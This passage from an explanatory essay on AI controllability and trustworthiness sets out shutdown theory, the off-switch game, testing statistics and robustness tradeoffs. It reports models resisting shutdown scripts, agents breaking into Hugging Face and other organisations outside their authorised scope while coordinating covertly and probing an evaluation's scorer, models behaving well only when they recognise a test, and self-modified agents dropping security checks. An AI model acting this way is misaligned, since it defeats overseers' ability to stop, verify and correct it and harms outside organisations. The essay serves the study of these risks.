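$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

In this notation, do(H = 0) means that the researcher makes the request happen instead of observing only the cases where it occurs on its own. If only those cases counted, a chatbot that talked every user out of making the request would be rated perfectly obedient.

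The human is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, shutting the agent down has a higher expected value than letting it continue. An agent can destroy her vigilance by hiding information, even if it never disobeys her. Finally, the agent is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her no worse off, on average, than the neutral level. Caution is needed because an agent that had taken over a hospital might be obedient and keep the staff fully informed, and they would still not dare to switch it off.

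Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such an agent does no harm on average. If shutting down is better for the human than continuing, she asks for it because she is vigilant, and the obedient agent complies. The agent therefore continues only when that is at least as good for her as shutting down, and caution means that shutting down is worth at least 0.

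Shutdown instructability resembles an older, informal definition of corrigibility. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any agents it creates. Shutdown instructability covers much of this but is looser about manipulation. An agent could satisfy it while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if it also cured cancer and left them better off overall. Its advantage is that it concerns behaviour instead of intentions, so testers don't have to look inside the agent.

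It might be simpler to build an agent that knows when it ought to shut down, a property called shutdown alignment. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot could manipulate a user, work out what she really values, and then shut down exactly when that was best for her, regardless of what she had told it to do. This would serve her well unless she wanted it to follow her instructions. Carey and Everitt show that an agent's obedience protects people even when their values change, provided the people remain vigilant, whereas shutdown alignment does not.

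These definitions describe the goal, but they are hard to apply. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. If a developer could write that down, they could tell the agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. Shutdown can also be hard to define when an agent runs an electricity grid or has passed its work to other agents. Finally, the proof requires the agent to obey with probability 1, which no finite number of successful tests can establish for a trained network.

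### The off-switch game

The programmers in Soares's work wanted an agent that would tolerate correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would benefit from being corrected. The robot in the game can act without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the human but is unsure what that is.

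Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options then have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a perfectly informed human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, even without a rule requiring it.

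Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e, she blocks a good action or allows a bad one with that probability, and deferring yields

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 10=6-10e$$

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is harmful. In general, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is better exactly when e is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer to anyone who would be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted.

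| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a perfect one, and if there is any chance that the human will make a mistake, it does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of this result, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it by treating the human's preferences as information that she has and the robot lacks. Disabling the switch is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But the confidence in the table is the robot's own estimate,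 which is dangerous because a robot that is certain and wrong ignores the person who could have corrected it.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since it would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on strong assumptions: waiting carries no penalty, there is only one decision, and the human's choice reflects what the action is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring to her would never beat the better of the other two options. The result also assumes that she is the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot could learn them elsewhere, it might disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself. Carey and Everitt add that agents built on this principle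 can ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs about human values, which is when people most need to correct them.

Most importantly, the robot's actual goal in the game is the human's good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can assume this because they designed the game, but developers of a language model can only train it towards that goal.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently (Thornley, 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Here, words such as "goal" and "prefer" mean only that the agent acts as if it had goals and preferences.

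Soares and colleagues considered a method called utility indifference. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 1 to being shut down. It then has a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button. If its designers add a bonus of 9 whenever someone presses the button, both outcomes have a value of 10 and the agent no longer has that reason.

But an indifferent agent also has no incentive to help. As Carey and Everitt explain, it plans its early actions as if no order to shut down will come, so it will not maintain equipment that it needs only for shutting down, or make sure that the people at the button have the right facts. It may also create other agents that don't shut down, if those are quicker to build. A later variant, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare both for shutdown and for continued operation while ignoring its own influence on which one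 occurs. This removes the problem of creating agents that don't shut down, but the agent still has no incentive to inform the human properly. By 2023, according to Carey and Everitt, nobody had found an algorithm with the right incentives across a plausible range of toy examples.

Thornley proved three theorems that help to explain why the problem is hard. The first concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone or change the chance that someone presses it. Suppose people will press it with probability 0.5, and the agent can reduce this to 0.1. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5 and interfering has an expected value of 9. The theorem applies, without such numbers, to any agent that has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of what it prefers, and doesn't mind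 interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause a press if it prefers to be off.

Thornley's second theorem shows how difficult it is for an agent to have no preference about the shutdown button. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between 0 and 5 of them, either in a short run that ends in early shutdown or in a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one, because it prefers 3 facts in a long run to 2. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible comparisons between a short run and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

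Thornley's third theorem shows how patience can lead an agent to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that will give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step is patient in an ordinary, useful way. Under the theorem's conditions, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown.

Thornley objects to the obvious solution of training agents to dislike interfering with the button, and the objection is a specific case of the persistence argument. Developers can penalise every form of interference they think of, such as blocking the button, making threats or building a decoy. But they can't tell afterwards whether the agent has learned a general aversion or a list of specific ones, or whether the aversion is strong enough to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

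Thornley himself proposes dropping an assumption behind the second and third theorems, that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the resulting agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. Between a short run and a long one it has a preference gap, which differs from indifference. One extra fact would tip an indifferent agent towards the long run, but an agent with a gap would still not prefer the long run however many extra facts were added. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game's uncertainty about human goals.

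Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave in this way, according to Thorstad. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The training rewarded them for choosing short and long runs equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever length they chose. They learned to do both almost perfectly. But these agents are much simpler than one with access to the internet, and Thornley's worry about whether a trained aversion generalises applies equally to a trained gap.

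Thorstad objects to how much the agent gives up. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, the agent still chooses each half the time, so it averages about 50 coins instead of 100. This is one example of a wider conflict between control and capability.

He also doubts that the theorems show a serious danger. His dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. Similarly, an agent may generally want to stay on but still want to shut down when asked, and Thornley's first theorem does not account for such requests. An urgent request suggests that the person has seen something wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent to defying them.

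This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it replaces one assumption with another. Developers do not know whether a particular trained agent cares about people's wishes in situations where nobody has tested it. Thorstad's main target is also narrower than the persistence argument. He doubts that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

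Some researchers have tried to calculate how likely an agent is to resist shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, resistance is very likely in certain new situations, because far more of those goals favour staying on than favour shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about what the agent will do. Both objections are persuasive, though neither provides a better estimate.

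### What models do when shutdown approaches

In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

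At that stage, the models had a task that the script would interrupt, and nobody had asked them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

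Most of the resistance disappeared when people made their wishes clear, which suggests that the models were more likely too focused on the task than trying to protect themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, but control still depended on how the request was worded, and operators in an emergency may not word theirs well. The models also date from 2025, and results from a single maths task are weak evidence about other work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's run into a shutdown test, which should broaden the evidence.

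### Agents outside their authorised scope

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

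METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until a week after it ended, so it could not order them to stop during the attack. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether they would have obeyed. The system failed ISO/IEC's condition that it must show its state to the controller. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the weak point was vigilance. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but not in time to protect Hugging Face.

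Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). People had set up those evaluations wrongly, so the breaches are evidence about faulty boundaries at least as much as about the models, though the cause made no difference to the organisations breached.

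OpenAI acted more quickly in September, when it stopped a training run after an agent reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Control worked in both cases and did not require a theory of why the agents behaved as they did.

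The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside their scope. It tested them in a simulated network with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate on which the persistence argument depends therefore rose more than fourfold on this test. Some of the rise may reflect skill, because the institute counted completed attacks and a less capable model may try and fail.

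## Trustworthiness and the evidence it needs

A manager deciding whether to give an agent access to her company's records can look up figures like the AI Security Institute's, but they come from other people's tests. She wants to know how the agent will behave in her own company and what evidence would justify relying on it.

Standards bodies discuss this as trustworthiness. The words "in a verifiable way" in its definition come from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), where verifying includes measuring whether a system meets stakeholders' expectations and showing this with objective evidence. An agent that has never deleted the wrong record therefore doesn't meet the definition if its owners can't show that they can expect the same in future.

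### Three official accounts

The ISO/IEC definition does not specify what stakeholders expect. It comes with fifteen examples of characteristics that may matter, depending on the product and sector. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk management framework, specifies seven characteristics. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists a different set of seven requirements.

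| Topic | ISO/IEC's examples | NIST's characteristics | EU expert group's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Reliability, accuracy | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security | Security, resilience | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Human control | Controllability | No separate item (part of "safe") | Human agency and oversight |
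| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Openness | Transparency, accountability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; accountability |
| Fairness | None | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Society and environment | None | No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |

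The lists differ most over whose interests count. If only the buyer's expectations matter, a hiring tool that reliably picks the applicants its buyer wants can satisfy the ISO/IEC definition while discriminating against women. It would fail on both of the other lists, and the EU group adds that trustworthy AI has to be lawful and ethical as well as robust.

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, so privacy or transparency cannot make a system trustworthy if it does its job badly. NIST also considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic.

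NIST's robustness requirement is much harder to meet than the rest because it covers unanticipated uses as well as expected ones, and the system should keep potential harm to people small even then. Developers should measure accuracy on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, which is demanding but possible. Nobody can assemble a test set that represents unanticipated uses, and the argument that safety problems may last until the theory matures is about those uses.

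NIST is revising the framework. It has also drafted a method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on standard tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The comment period ran until 6 October 2026. Custom tests should match an organisation's expected use more closely, but they don't solve the problem of unexpected use.

### Trust and reliance

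Some philosophers think "trustworthy" is the wrong word for a machine. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed if it breaks, but they may feel betrayed if a friend who promised to wake them doesn't bother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* discusses the work of Annette Baier, who thought the possibility of betrayal distinguishes trust from mere reliance. For Baier, trusting a friend means counting on the friend's goodwill. Russell Hardin thought it means counting on the friend's own interest in keeping up the relationship.

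*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that an AI system is not a suitable object for the kind of trust that patients place in a doctor, because it has no goodwill towards them and no motive to act in their interests. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that AI has no emotions and cannot be held responsible for its actions. It argues that what people call rational trust in AI is really reliance, and that the word "trustworthy" diverts responsibility from those who develop and use AI.

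Some philosophers don't accept the distinction. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, and a machine can meet that condition as well as a person. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites a definition of mere reliance as acting in light of the probability that a technology will perform successfully. The manager wants to know this probability whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance, so she doesn't need to settle the dispute.

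The distinction matters in practice when deciding how closely to monitor an agent. Watching a friend closely is a sign that you don't trust him, and he may resent it. An agent's owner has no such reason to hold back, and she should not stop checking just because people talk about trusting the agent.

### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trustworthiness relative to a contract, which is an explicit or implicit statement of what the system should do and in what context. For the agent that deletes old customer records, the contract might be to delete every record more than five years old from one named database, except those on a protected list. The agent is trustworthy with respect to this contract if it can fulfil it. The manager trusts the agent if she believes it can and accepts the risk of being wrong.

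Her trust is *warranted* if the agent's capability causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. Suppose 80 of 100 employees approve the agent's list of deletions without reading it. The developers then double the agent's error rate, and 78 still approve the list unread. Hardly any of their trust was warranted, because it barely depended on how good the agent was.

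An attractive interface can produce trust of this kind. Companies with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so users may take a good interface as a sign of a good model, but improving the interface does not improve the model's predictions. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. In experiments, even data scientists, who understand some of the mathematics, have placed unwarranted trust in models.

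A user can also trust a system too little. The agents that reproduced published research in the earlier example were nearly always right, but they reported low confidence, and a user who believed those reports would have distrusted them.

Someone can also be right by luck, as when she trusts a good model because she likes its logo. Philosophers therefore distinguish *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, which is trust in something trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that the two are independent. A manager can test an agent thoroughly and still trust a bad one.

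Jacovi and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a fact about the agent, even if nobody can find it out, while ISO/IEC's definition also requires verification. The second step of the persistence argument is that no theory predicts a system's behaviour in untested conditions. This counts directly against trustworthiness as ISO/IEC defines it, but not as Jacovi and colleagues do, since an agent that nobody can predict might still keep its contract every time.

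People can judge whether a system is trustworthy by its reasoning or by its record. Similarly, a patient may believe a doctor who cites respectable studies, or may prefer one with years of correct diagnoses. Judging the reasoning requires understanding how the system actually reached its answer and knowing what good reasoning would look like. This is seldom possible for a network with hundreds of billions of weights, so people usually have to rely on its record.

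According to the subtitle of *Trust in AI* (2022), interaction with a system as a black box is necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. The paper defines a trustworthiness score as a person's estimate of how likely the model is to keep its contract, given evidence about its behaviour. People then weigh this score against the consequences of failure to decide how much human involvement the system needs. The highest reasonable score depends on how much a record without failures proves.

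### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have just seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a record would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a probability below 5 per cent, so the limit is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

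Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, testers would see at least one failure at least 95 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent therefore describes the method, not the probability that the system is good enough.

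| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140 million |
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each office task. A model that succeeded on all 20 may still fail the same task one time in seven. At the other end of the table, three million trials without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, but a widely used chatbot with that rate could still fail a thousand people every day. If one trial fails, testers need about 4.7 million trials in total, instead of 3 million, to show a rate below one in a million.

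*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 for every 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

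Engineers often need much lower failure rates. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), eighteen senior practitioners described how their organisations establish trust in software that involves generative AI. One, who designs driver-assistance systems, aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. If 100,000 drivers each used the system for an hour a day, this would take more than eight years. Testing for aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require 10,000 machines to run continuously for 34 years without such a failure.

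Two papers established this limit for software long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that ordinary testing would take far too long to confirm the very low failure rates that such software requires, and that extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs doesn't solve the problem. They also considered having several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which experiments cannot establish at such low failure rates. The same difficulty arises when one AI model checks another's work.

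Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from a tester's beliefs. Suppose she starts with no opinion and considers every failure rate equally plausible. After she has seen the software run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

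After a thousand hours without failure, she thus has an even chance of another thousand, and a 99 per cent chance of only about ten more. Other evidence, such as a good design or a predecessor's record, can make her more confident. But to establish the failure rates that aviation requires, she would need to be almost certain of them before the test began, so the test would add little.

A chatbot used a billion times a day goes through three billion trials in three days, and its developers can learn things from public use that they could not have learned from any laboratory test. However, the public suffers the failures, and the developers have to notice them, which is hard when failed attempts look normal, as many did in Li and colleagues' study. If people notice only a fraction d of all failures, then n trials with no noticed failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(dn) instead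 of 3/n. If they notice one failure in ten, three million uses with no noticed failures show only that the rate is below one in 100,000.

The trials also have to be independent. A developer who tests 1,000 situations with 3,000 slightly different wordings each has run three million trials. But if failures depend mainly on the situation, she has learned about as much as she would from 1,000 trials, and her upper bound on the chance of failure in a new situation is closer to 0.3 per cent than to one in a million.

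### When tests do not resemble use

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the system's use. To see how much depends on this, divide the possible uses into kinds. Let q be a kind's share of real use, t its share of the tests, and p the probability that the system fails on it. Then

$$\text{failure rate in use}=\sum q\,p,\qquad \text{failure rate in tests}=\sum t\,p$$

If no kind of situation is more than W times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most W times the rate in the tests. Testers who undersample some kinds of situation by up to a factor of ten can therefore still bound the failure rate in use, at ten times the rate in the tests.

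But no such W exists for a kind of request that never appears in the tests. Suppose an assistant passes three million tests, but the tests left out a kind that makes up one in a thousand real requests. If it fails on 5 per cent of those requests, its overall failure rate is at least 50 in a million, or fifty times the supposed upper bound. More tests of the old kinds would not reveal this. Zhang's self-driving car has the same problem on any road that its developers did not simulate.

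Jacovi and colleagues consider records of real use the most representative evidence about a system, although these go out of date as use changes. Testers cannot choose what the records contain, so a serious but rare situation may be missing. A purpose-made test set lets them concentrate on one clause of the contract, such as not discriminating by race, but does not show how often each situation arises in real use. A company with a high-risk agent would want both kinds of evidence.

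The sampling assumption fails when people search for inputs that cause failures, so random testing is weak evidence of security. Suppose that one wording in a billion makes a bank's agent send money to a stranger. Ordinary customers would almost never hit on it, but a thief can use a computer to try millions of wordings and reuse one that works. If he publishes it, thousands of others can use it the same day. The failure rate in use then rises from negligible to whatever rate the thieves choose, even though the model has not changed. Testers therefore have to search as hard as an attacker would. If they find nothing, the result shows only that a search with that much skill and effort found no failures, and it can't be used as a failure rate.

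### Updates

A record of trials without failures applies only to the version tested. If a developer runs 100,000 trials on each new version and sees no failures, she can show that the current version fails less than about three times in 100,000. Combining the trials from ten versions would give a bound ten times lower, but only by assuming that the updates did not change the failure rate, which is what she is trying to find out.

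Users also lose evidence when a system is updated. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which a system gives a new answer to an old question and expert users cannot tell why. Over months, users learn where a system is strong and where it needs checking. For example, the clerk who reads an agent's replies to complaints may have learned that its replies about refunds are always right and its replies about warranties are often wrong, so she checks only the warranty replies. If an update improves the warranty replies but spoils some of the refund replies, she will miss the new errors, even though the agent's average score may have risen.

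A system that never changes will gradually stop fitting its surroundings, but if every change were announced, users would stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose setting thresholds and telling users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system.

The EU's AI Act has a coarser threshold. The provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Many retrainings don't meet that threshold but may still matter to the clerk.

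*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes that an updated system still counts as the same one when it performs the same function and has a compatible level of trustworthiness, judged by the same criteria. This definition is sensible, but it doesn't let developers carry old test results over to a new version, because they have to test the new version to know that its level is compatible.

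The difficulty grows when AI systems change themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one agent rewrites another agent and its own method of improvement. Some of the scoring tasks involved websites with self-issued security certificates. In response, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which protect users from impostor sites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

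Testers who looked only at scores on the original tasks would have seen the improvement but not the new weakness. Pu and colleagues conclude that changes to the method used to improve a system may invalidate earlier checks, and that evidence must cover successive versions of the system. They also found that researchers studying such methods focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints and human intervention still work.

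### Models that recognise a test

In principle, testers can correct for most of these differences by sampling more carefully. But if a model can recognise tests, it may behave well only when it detects signs of one, and better sampling of topics and tasks won't remove that difference.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. They trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that a user needed. Covert behaviour became much rarer. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests. In one experimental training run, the rate of such recognition rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

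The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in ordinary use and never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a fraction r of tests. Testers will then measure

$$p\,(1-r)$$

If p is 10 per cent and r is 20.6 per cent, they measure 7.9 per cent, a moderate error that they can correct. If r is 99 per cent, they measure 0.1 per cent. A model that recognises every test produces a perfect record however badly it behaves elsewhere, so three million clean trials would provide no more evidence than three.

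The correction depends on knowing r, and the best evidence about r comes from what a model writes while it reasons. But a model could respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful for detecting what the model was doing. If that continues, testers will find it harder to tell whether a good result reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. They can make tests more realistic or build them from records of real work, but they will be less able to check whether this worked.

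Testing is still useful, because one observed failure is solid evidence that a system can fail. But tests are much better at revealing faults than at showing that a system has none. Someone who needs a very low failure rate therefore also needs other evidence, such as a proof about part of the system or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

The manager can also reduce what she needs to show about the model. Bosch and colleagues found that organisations establish trust in four ways, which they call operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. Some engineers who use containment treat the model as untrusted and build the protection into the software around it. If the manager gives her agent only a copy of the customer database, she no longer needs to know how often it deletes the wrong records, but she does need to know that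 it cannot reach the original.

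## Where the properties conflict

Restricting the agent to a copy protects the original but makes the agent less useful, because somebody then has to check its changes and apply them to the original. Some conflicts between properties follow from a theorem, so better engineering cannot remove them. Others result from the limits of present methods, and better methods may reduce them. Still others arise because people want different things, and somebody has to decide whose interests count. A predictive theory of AI might well reduce the conflicts that result from present methods, but it could not remove those that follow from a theorem or decide whose interests count.

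### Robustness and accuracy

An image classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an adversary has altered each picture by up to some small, fixed amount. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple setting in which no classifier can score very well on both.

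Each example in their setting has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also receives m weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, m = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. The strong feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time, so training for accuracy produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

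Now let an adversary change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. But it moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their average now gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le \delta\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

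This is because an attacked example looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. In ordinary data, the strong and weak features point to different classes about 5 per cent of the time, and in those cases the weak features are right. Under attack, they point to different classes about 95 per cent of the time, and the strong feature is right. A classifier that follows the strong feature in a fifth of these cases gets 1 per cent of ordinary examples wrong and 19 per cent of attacked examples right.

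| Standard accuracy of at least | Robust accuracy of at most |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the results in the first row. More data does not help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

This theorem applies only to data of this kind. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues in reply that photographs are different. It calls a set of classes *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Someone who knew the classes completely could then label each picture by the class that contains the nearest example. If an adversary moves a picture of a dog by less than r, it is still less than r from a dog and more than r from every cat, so the label stays correct and accuracy is 100 per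 cent on both original and altered pictures.

They measured the separation in four standard sets of images. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible change to a pixel. The usual attack changes pixels by up to 0.031, so a separation of twice that, 0.062, would be enough. The other sets were also sufficiently separated, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures. In the setting of Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap because they follow normal distributions, which extend without limit.

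Yang and colleagues measured finite samples, so they can't rule out rare pictures that lie closer together. A good classifier may also exist without there being a known way to find it. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, its standard accuracy was 93.8 per cent and its robust accuracy was 0. Adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and trains the network on the results, gave a standard accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a robust accuracy of 43.5 per cent. The second network labelled 99.8 per cent of its training pictures correctly, so it had learned them but generalised poorly to new ones. Switching off random parts of a network during training, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, improved robust accuracy for some methods. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is caused by the training methods and is not inherent.

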